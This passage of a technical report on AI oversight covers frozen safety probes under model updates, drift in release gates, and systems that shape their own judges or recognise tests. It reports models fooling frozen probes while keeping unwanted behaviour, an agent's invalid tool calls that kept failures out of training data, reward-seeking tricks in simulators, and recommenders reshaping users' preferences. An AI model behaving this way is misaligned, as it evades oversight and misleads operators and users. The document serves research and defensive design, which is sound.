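Published tests of a planner's frozen cost function on a relearned world model appear to be very rare. The closest evidence comes from probes, which are small classifiers that detect something, such as a harmful request, from a language model's internal activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of internal variables, much like the robot's cost function. Several papers from 2026 examine what happens to a frozen probe when the language model changes.

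In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for four properties on two language models and applied them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. Duan measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Storing the model's numbers at lower precision rarely harmed the probes, with at most 3.3 per cent in any such group losing 0.05 or more. After fine-tuning with small add-on sets of weights, between 43 and 54 per cent lost that much, and about one in seven fell below 0.70, Duan's minimum for a usable probe. Probes for private information were affected most. Duan notes that these failures would go unnoticed unless the probes were measured again.

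The information usually survived. Duan fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, using pairs of activations for the same unlabelled prompts, and then applied the old probe. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. Recovering half of the lost AUC counted as a repair, which is a modest standard, but for the privacy probes the map restored nearly all of it.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports a faster decline in small language models, where probes fell nearly to chance within 1,500 further training steps. An affine map, which can stretch and shift the variables as well as rotate them, restored the probes in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance, so an operator who corrects a cost function only for rotation may leave much of the error in place.

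Dingeto also produced a case that no map could repair. One training objective pulled the model's activations towards a simplified reconstruction of themselves. Even newly trained probes couldn't recover details that a probe had previously read, yet the model predicted text as well as before. An operator who judged the update by its predictions would have accepted it. Dingeto's remedy adds small linear predictors during training, which force the model to keep chosen content readable. On a model with 160 million parameters, this raised the AUC of new probes from about 0.8 to between 0.97 and 0.99, with little or no loss in text prediction. The warehouse robot's operator could similarly train every new encoder to keep hazard readable, but would need labelled hazards and would have to know in advance which content matters.

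A large rotation doesn't always harm a probe. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUC on the original set of prompts changed by no more than 0.027, and the size of the angle did not predict the change. If rotation were the only influence, a probe would keep cos θ of the separation between the two classes, where θ is the angle of rotation, or 87 per cent at 30 degrees. On the four successors distilled from a reasoning model, the probes kept between 88 and 98 per cent, more than their angles predicted. On the four instruction-tuned successors, some probes kept more than predicted and others less.

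The robot's cost performs worse because brightness varies as much as hazard does. If brightness ranged only from 0 to 0.1, scenes with a hazard would have costs between 0.82 and 0.87 after the rotation, and scenes without one would have costs between −0.05 and 0, so the cost would still separate them easily. The damage therefore depends on both the angle and how much the newly mixed-in variable varies.

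Tsatsos's result is less reassuring for a cost than for a detector. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same when their level changes. At their default threshold, the original probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, and 38 to 68 per cent when applied to the successors that had learned from a reasoning model. A planner adds its hazard cost to other terms, such as travel time. If every hazard cost doubled, AUC would stay the same, but the robot would act as if the weight on hazards had doubled.

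These results conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of prompts that sound dangerous but may be harmless. Duan's most stable probe used the same set, and only 8 per cent of its cases showed a large drop. But *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also used XSTest, and found that ordinary probes on a 3-billion-parameter model lost 8 to 10 points of AUC, on a scale of 100, after fine-tuning. An operator can't infer from any of these studies how a particular update will affect a particular cost.

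The same paper tests a representation that should be less sensitive to rotation. This representation describes each input by its similarity to fixed anchor examples instead of by the model's raw coordinates. A rotation turns the input and the anchors together, so the angles between them stay the same. Anchors spread over the whole dataset substantially reduced the losses. Local anchors reduced them on the 3-billion-parameter model but increased them on a 7-billion-parameter model.

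All these studies changed the model for reasons unrelated to the probe. A frozen probe performs worse when training also optimises for its score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that models learned to satisfy frozen probes while keeping the unwanted behaviour, whereas refitting the probes after each model update did change the behaviour.

### Four remedies

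The most direct remedy is to freeze the encoder that the cost uses and let the rest of the world model keep learning. The cost then always reads the same variables. Running and maintaining a second encoder is probably manageable, but planning becomes harder. A planner scores imagined futures, and the new world model predicts those in its own variables. The operator must therefore train a second predictor for the frozen variables or translate between the two sets, and the translation can introduce errors. Naiff and Goel suggest training a separate impact classifier without changing the world model. Training the classifier then doesn't cause the problem, but if the world model keeps learning afterwards, the variables the classifier reads will also change.

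Defining the cost on raw observations avoids the encoder. The commenter who criticised Armstrong's definition recommends this, with rewards that refer only to sensor readings and motor commands. The planner still has to predict future readings, but the operator can check those predictions against the readings that arrive. De Blanc found such goals unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and a signal is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate. The heating controller could still warm its thermometer instead of the building. Sensors also don't measure most of what people care about. A camera image is a raw observation, but a cost that recognises distress in the image has to contain a learned encoder, which the operator then has to freeze.

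A third option is to version the encoder and the cost as one unit, so that every retrained encoder counts as an objective release and goes through the gate. The release record already has a row for the encoder, so most of the added work is testing. A world model retrained every night would need 365 gated releases a year. The operator can automate most of the gate, or retrain less often and accept a less accurate world model. For routine updates, Duan's map offers a first repair that takes little work. Duan also shows that information available before an update helps to predict which probes will fail, which could help the operator decide what to test first, but warns that prediction must not replace measurement. Versioning ensures that someone has to check the new scores before the planner uses them, but it doesn't make them correct.

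The fourth remedy provides that check. The operator keeps a fixed set of perhaps 500 situations that people have judged, and recomputes their costs after every world-model update. This takes minutes, and people have to judge the situations only once. The operator must store the original sensor data, because stored internal variables would come from the old encoder. The test should compare the costs themselves as well as their order, for the reason Tsatsos's thresholds illustrate.

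The choice of situations matters more than their number. With only dark scenes, the robot's operator would see hazard costs fall from 1 to 0.87 and might dismiss the change as noise, while a single bright hazard would show a fall to 0.37. The operator can also look beyond the judged set by computing last week's costs with both encoders and inspecting the scenes where the costs differ most. A new camera can make the whole set useless because the new encoder may not accept the old recordings.

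Freezing the encoder keeps a cost stable, but combining the third and fourth remedies is probably better for most systems because the cost can then use what the world model learns. A small system with a few well-measured goals may need only the second remedy.

### Situations the old model could not represent

Suppose the warehouse starts storing lithium batteries, which can catch fire when damaged. The new encoder learns a variable for swollen casings, which the old one lacks. If the cost keeps using the old encoder, frozen, it will score a swollen battery as an ordinary box. A cost on raw observations has no term for swelling unless someone installs a suitable sensor. If the operator versions the encoder with the cost and fits a map using old recordings, those recordings contain nothing that links the new variable to hazard. The fixed set of judged situations has no swollen batteries either,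 so every test will pass.

All four remedies preserve or check judgements that people have already made, and nobody has judged this case. The operator therefore needs a way to find such cases. De Blanc's two maps suggest one, although he doesn't propose it. In the corridor, an agent at either end that translates its location from the new model to the old and back returns to the same end with near certainty. An agent in the middle returns there only 28 per cent of the time, because the old model had no middle location. If a state often fails to return to itself, this suggests that the old model couldn't express it. The same failure when translating from old to new and back suggests that the new model has merged old categories.

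The operator could send scenes with a poor round trip to a person and penalize them heavily until that person has decided. Armstrong similarly suggests that a system act cautiously or ask for feedback when its model splinters. The commenter on his post doubted that any measure of uncertainty would catch every bad situation. A round trip can miss some, for example if swollen batteries are rare in the data used to fit the maps, because the error for them may then be too small to stand out.

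When the check does find one, the person has to decide how heavily to penalize a swollen battery compared with a blocked aisle or a late delivery. That decision changes the objective, so it needs its own release.

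## Drift across many releases and through feedback

Each check described so far applies to one update at a time, so small losses can add up to drift over a series of releases that all pass. The system can also change the people who judge it and affect the data used for its next objective, and it may behave differently in tests than in use.

### Small losses that add up

If a gate accepts any candidate that scores no more than one point below the version it replaces, the score can fall twenty points over twenty releases without any release failing the test. Twenty releases would take about four days at the fastest pace that Jackson and colleagues report for Cursor, which is one release every five hours.

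Statisticians know this problem from drug trials, where they call it bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last one approved, a series of approvals can end with a much worse drug. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated this for diagnostic software. An update was acceptable if it improved either sensitivity (the share of ill patients the software identifies) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) and reduced the other by no more than five points. The simulated developer kept proposing models that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Each update met the rule, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

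| Approval rule | Models approved, including the first | Final specificity | Final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first model | 1.0 | 78.7 | 78.8 |
| Compare with the last approved model | 9.9 | 71.9 | 71.5 |
| Compare with the first model | 2.2 | 77.8 | 77.9 |
| Compare with every approved model, under an error budget | 2.0 | 78.1 | 77.8 |

The figures are averages over 50 runs of 200 rounds. Comparing only with the last approved model lost about seven points on each measure. The strictest rule avoided this, but it was slower to approve real improvements. In a simulation where every proposal was four points better than the model in use, average specificity over the run was 75.3 under the strictest rule and 77.0 when proposals were compared only with the last approved model.

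Language models can lose abilities between training rounds. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes a chat model trained in successive rounds. In each early round, the team sampled answers from the latest model, selected the best with a reward model, and trained on those. The third version, trained only on the second version's samples, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines, although the models were improving overall. The team then added the best samples from all earlier rounds and reported a considerable improvement, but published no figures.

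Newer measurements show larger losses. *SafeAnchor* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on three subject areas in turn, and its safety score fell from 91.4 to 78.3, then 61.5, then 43.6. Mixing safety examples into the training data, a remedy similar to Meta's, raised the final score to 64.8. A method that also protected the parts of the model most closely tied to safety raised it to 85.2. Any reasonable gate would have stopped the first step, so the experiment is better evidence that losses compound than that they go unnoticed. The fine-tuning was also meant to teach the model new subjects, not to change its objective.

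*The Moving Target* (2026) compared adjacent generations of open chat models on trustworthiness benchmarks. The newer model scored lower in 19 of 40 comparisons, and the average change, up or down, was 8 points. Developers may have changed almost everything between those generations, but the result is a reason not to assume that a later version keeps an earlier one's gains.

### Fixed references and total budgets

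The operator can limit the total loss by comparing each candidate with a fixed reference as well as with the incumbent. If no release may score more than three points below release 1, the total loss stays within three points, apart from measurement error, however many releases follow. The operator could instead set a cumulative budget and add up the losses between successive releases, but this is less accurate because the errors can add up too. If each comparison is accurate to within half a point, the total after twenty comparisons could be wrong by ten points, while a direct comparison with release 1 would still be accurate to within half a point. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) lists a fixed reference and a cumulative budget among the possible policies, but doesn't test either.

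The gate's mistakes add up too. Even if it passes only 0.5 per cent of bad candidates, the chance that it passes at least one of a hundred such candidates is 39 per cent. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) finds that errors also accumulate in checks at fixed confidence levels of 95 and 99.5 per cent.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) instead divides one error budget among all future audits, giving audit number k a share proportional to 1/k². From a total of 5 per cent, the first audit gets about 3 per cent, the tenth 0.03 per cent and the hundredth 0.0003 per cent, and the shares never add up to more than 5 per cent. By the formula that Renggli and colleagues use for sample sizes, the hundredth audit needs only about 3.6 times as many cases as the first, but every audit needs new cases. A loss budget is still needed alongside the error budget, because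 even a gate that never made a mistake would approve twenty losses of one point each.

A model's behaviour can also change while its score stays level. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, trained a language model on medical questions and found that its accuracy on other subjects rose by 1.1 points, but that it changed its answers to 9.9 per cent of those other questions. They propose that the developer declare, before training, which inputs the update is meant to affect, and publish a hash of that declaration so that nobody can change it later. The operator then runs both versions on real traffic and, without needing labels, counts every changed decision outside the declared scope, whether or not the new decision is better.

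These limits add up across updates. If each of four updates changes at most 5 per cent of decisions outside its own scope, unapproved changes outside all four scopes can affect at most 20 per cent of traffic. Ordinary training rarely meets the 5 per cent limit. When Usama and Qadir fine-tuned models for a subject or a policy by training small add-on sets of weights, only about 7 to 36 per cent of the changed decisions fell inside the declared scope. Training the candidate to reproduce the incumbent's decisions on unlabelled prompts reduced the changes enough to meet the limit, including after reinforcement learning.

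The method works for multiple-choice answers and similar decisions, so it would suit the heating controller's valve settings. It doesn't yet work for open-ended chat, where no update passed. Processing the same prompts in different batches changed the substance of 11 to 21 per cent of responses, even though the model was unchanged.

### Why a reference ages

A fixed reference protects less as the system improves. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, the proposed models improved for fifteen rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The rule that compared candidates only with the first model let most of the declines through, because even a much worse model still beat the original. Under this rule, the approved model finished at about 75 per cent on both measures, against 80 per cent under the rule that compared candidates with every approved model.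 An operator can get much of this benefit by adding the best release so far as a second reference.

Even the stricter rule can fail when conditions change. Feng's team simulated candidates that were worse than the incumbent on average but better at certain times. Some passed the rule during their good periods, and average specificity over the run was 68.7 per cent, lower than the 71.1 per cent from never updating. For the heating controller, an objective that works badly in spring may pass if the reference is made up of winter mornings.

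The judge that scores the reference can change too. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment with GPT-4o as the evaluator, in which the effect under study averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 but was zero in all eight runs in June, with the same protocol and the same dated model name. The researchers infer that the provider silently updated the model, though they can't confirm this from outside and have only one such case. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that one component of a hosted model's bias halved between June and August while a related component stayed the same. It concludes that a model's behavior can change even when its weights don't, because the provider can change how it runs the model. An operator who relies on a hosted judge should therefore store some of the cases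 it has judged, along with its verdicts, and have it judge them again before each audit.

Eventually the operator has to replace the reference. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) shows how to divide the error budget when this happens, by giving each version of a benchmark its own share of the total. The new version starts without the old evidence, so tests on it are less able to detect differences at first.

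Changing the reference release can let the total loss exceed the budget. Suppose releases 2 to 20 have used 2.5 of the three permitted points. If release 20 becomes the reference and receives a fresh allowance of three, the system can end up 5.5 points below release 1. The operator should either carry over the remaining half point or have someone explicitly approve the 2.5-point loss. A good time to decide would be the full expert review that Feng and colleagues suggest holding every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

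### When the system changes the people who judge it

A reference built from human judgements can also become outdated because the people change, and the system may have helped to change them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by giving the person a state θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function. The system's actions can alter θ as well as the outside world, so the same event may get a different score later.

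In one example, a recommender system can show conspiracy content to a user, Bob. At first he scores it at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores it at +100. If the system shows it three times, the total depends on which of these scores is used for each showing.

| Who scores the content | First time | Second time | Third time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
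| Bob as he was before | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Bob as he becomes | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |

Recommender systems trained on clicks roughly follow the first row, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. If doing nothing scores 0, changing Bob becomes the better option from the third time onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for people with two possible states. If the system can earn a higher average reward after changing the person than it could otherwise, changing them becomes the best policy once the system plans far enough ahead.

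Shortening the planning horizon removes this incentive but can create others. Clickbait, for instance, raises engagement immediately and reduces trust later, so the incentive to use it is strongest for a system that ignores later effects.

The system can't alter past judgements, such as a test set that people labelled last year, but using that set as the pass mark amounts to choosing the second row. That choice gives the right answer for Bob and may give the wrong one for someone whose views have matured. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user, Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when training begins. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

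Suppose users now disagree with 60 of the 500 judgements in a test set. The system may have manipulated them or taught them something, and the scores would be the same either way. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about Bob's example, where the influence can seem desirable if the story changes but the numbers stay the same. Someone has to decide whose judgement counts, because adding test cases can't settle that question.

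Regular releases don't solve the problem either. Once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he will rate conspiracy content highly, so a reward model retrained on his new ratings will favor showing him more of it. The researchers compare eight ways of deciding which preferences the system should serve, and find that each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. One of their own proposals accepts a policy only if every version of the person considers it at least as good as doing nothing, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing.

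These constructed examples show that such incentives can exist, but not how common or strong they are in deployed systems. An operator can measure part of the effect with the holdout group described earlier. Every few months, the operator asks people inside and outside this group to judge the same fixed set of cases. If the two groups' answers diverge, the newer releases have probably influenced people's judgements. Comparing them with people who don't use the system would also reveal the influence of the older releases. Before anyone trains on the new ratings, reviewers can read the cases on which the groups differ and decide whether the influence is acceptable.

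### When the system shapes its next objective

A system can also affect its next objective without changing anyone's mind, because its behaviour determines which data the operator collects. Armstrong and colleagues show how this can distort behaviour with a variant of their example of the child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The mother is certain to answer "banker" (worth 10) and the father "doctor" (worth 1), but asking the mother costs 1 point whichever career the child ends up with. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. Under either reward function, the child would score 1 point more by asking the father, but accepts that loss to get the reward function that is easier to score highly on.

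An agent can also earn more reward by avoiding the question. In one of their experiments, both parents will say "doctor", and the agent knows it. Until it asks, it is scored on the average of the two reward functions. Going straight for the banker's money is worth half of 10, less 0.1 for the step, which is 4.9. Asking the father and then collecting the doctor's stethoscope is worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The trained agent learned not to ask. Its behaviour was worth −0.1 under the reward function it would have learned by asking. Cursor's Composer did something similar when it made invalid tool calls that kept its likely failures out of the training data.

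Human review between releases reduces the value of such behaviour. Suppose a reviewer notices a proportion q of the occasions when the child has picked the convenient parent, and imposes "doctor" instead. Asking the mother is then worth

10(1 − q) + q − 1 = 9 − 9q

on average, against 1 for asking the father. If the reviewer catches half of the attempts, asking the mother is still worth 4.5. The incentive disappears only when q exceeds 8/9, or about 89 per cent. A penalty for being caught would lower that threshold, but reviewers would then have to distinguish manipulation from ordinary behaviour that happens to produce favourable data.

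Many deployed policies have no incentive to make their next objective easier, because training rewards them only for what happens under the current release. A planner whose critic estimates rewards beyond the release date could have that incentive. Yet behaviour can spread through the data even when training doesn't reward influencing the next objective. Mentions of goblins grew across OpenAI's models partly because the company reused model outputs as training examples. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a survey, notes that some self-adapting language models supply the material for their own updates, which gives people fewer chances to intervene.

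Review therefore probably slows this drift more than it removes it. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. A series of releases based on the system's own logs is a slower process of the same kind. There appear to be no experiments on whether periodic review changes the incentive.

One proposed remedy is to define the objective by what people would have said if the system had not acted. An example compares three instructions about a reward written in an envelope. If someone wrote the reward an hour ago, the agent can't affect it. If someone will write it in an hour, the agent can write its own. If the instruction refers to what someone would have written in an hour had the agent never been switched on, the agent can still write in the envelope but gains nothing by doing so.

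No operator can observe that last case directly, but some data can approximate it. Before the release, the heating operator could choose the rooms to survey at random and take some of the ratings from the holdout buildings. Warming the rooms whose occupants usually answer surveys would then have much less effect on the next objective. However, people in the holdout buildings can't report faults that only the new release causes. The operator could use complaints from the other buildings to find those faults and write tests for them, and use only the ratings from the randomly chosen rooms to set the weights.

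### When behaviour in tests differs from behaviour in use

A behavioural gate is useful only if the system behaves in the tests as it will in use. Any system that can distinguish the two weakens the gate, whether or not it intends to deceive. A heating policy trained in both a simulator and real buildings might learn that simulated temperature readings contain no noise, and behave differently whenever the readings are that smooth.

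Suppose a system passes 300 tests without a failure. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate in use is probably below 1 per cent. But if it recognises nine in ten of them as tests and always behaves well when it does, only the other 30 provide evidence about its behaviour in use, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises to about 10 per cent.

Repeated use of the gate makes this worse. Suppose that of 100 candidates, five misbehave everywhere and one misbehaves only outside tests. A gate that catches 90 per cent of the first group lets through, on average, half a candidate from that group, plus the one that misbehaves only outside tests. The share of faulty candidates that misbehave only outside tests therefore rises from one in six before the gate to two in three after it.

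Models showed signs of recognising a test about as often in OpenAI's replayed conversations as in real use. Counting these signs can underestimate recognition, though, because a model may respond to the features of a test without mentioning them.

A system that recognises a test can look worse than it is. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano said that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and then tries tricks to get a better reward. He gave no figures. Tests in the simulator would then overstate misbehaviour in real use, but training there could also reinforce the tricks.

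A model might also serve its grader at other people's expense. OpenAI's alignment blog describes a way to test for this, in which researchers first train a model to believe that the grader prefers something, such as a particular way of writing loops in code. If the model then writes loops that way, it may only have inferred that the user wants this too, so the researchers also make the user or developer want the opposite, and the model has to choose. This could help identify a model that would exploit knowing it is being tested, though it doesn't measure whether the model can recognise tests.

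Testing on real traffic removes many of the clues. Jackson and colleagues say that the user is much harder to simulate than the computer, and real traffic includes real users. An operator can use the same grader for the gate's cases and the canary's requests, then compare the failure rates. If the candidate fails 3 of 1,500 tests (0.2 per cent) but 200 of 10,000 real requests (2 per cent), the real requests may be harder. To check, the operator can replay the 200 failed requests several times in the test environment. If the candidate now handles most of them well, the difference probably comes from the environment, not the requests.

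Real traffic can reveal a failure only after someone has been exposed to it, so the canary should stay small and the system's permissions limited. Real traffic also includes only situations that have already occurred. For example, a system that misbehaves only when it gains access to a payment account will pass every check on real traffic until someone gives it that access.
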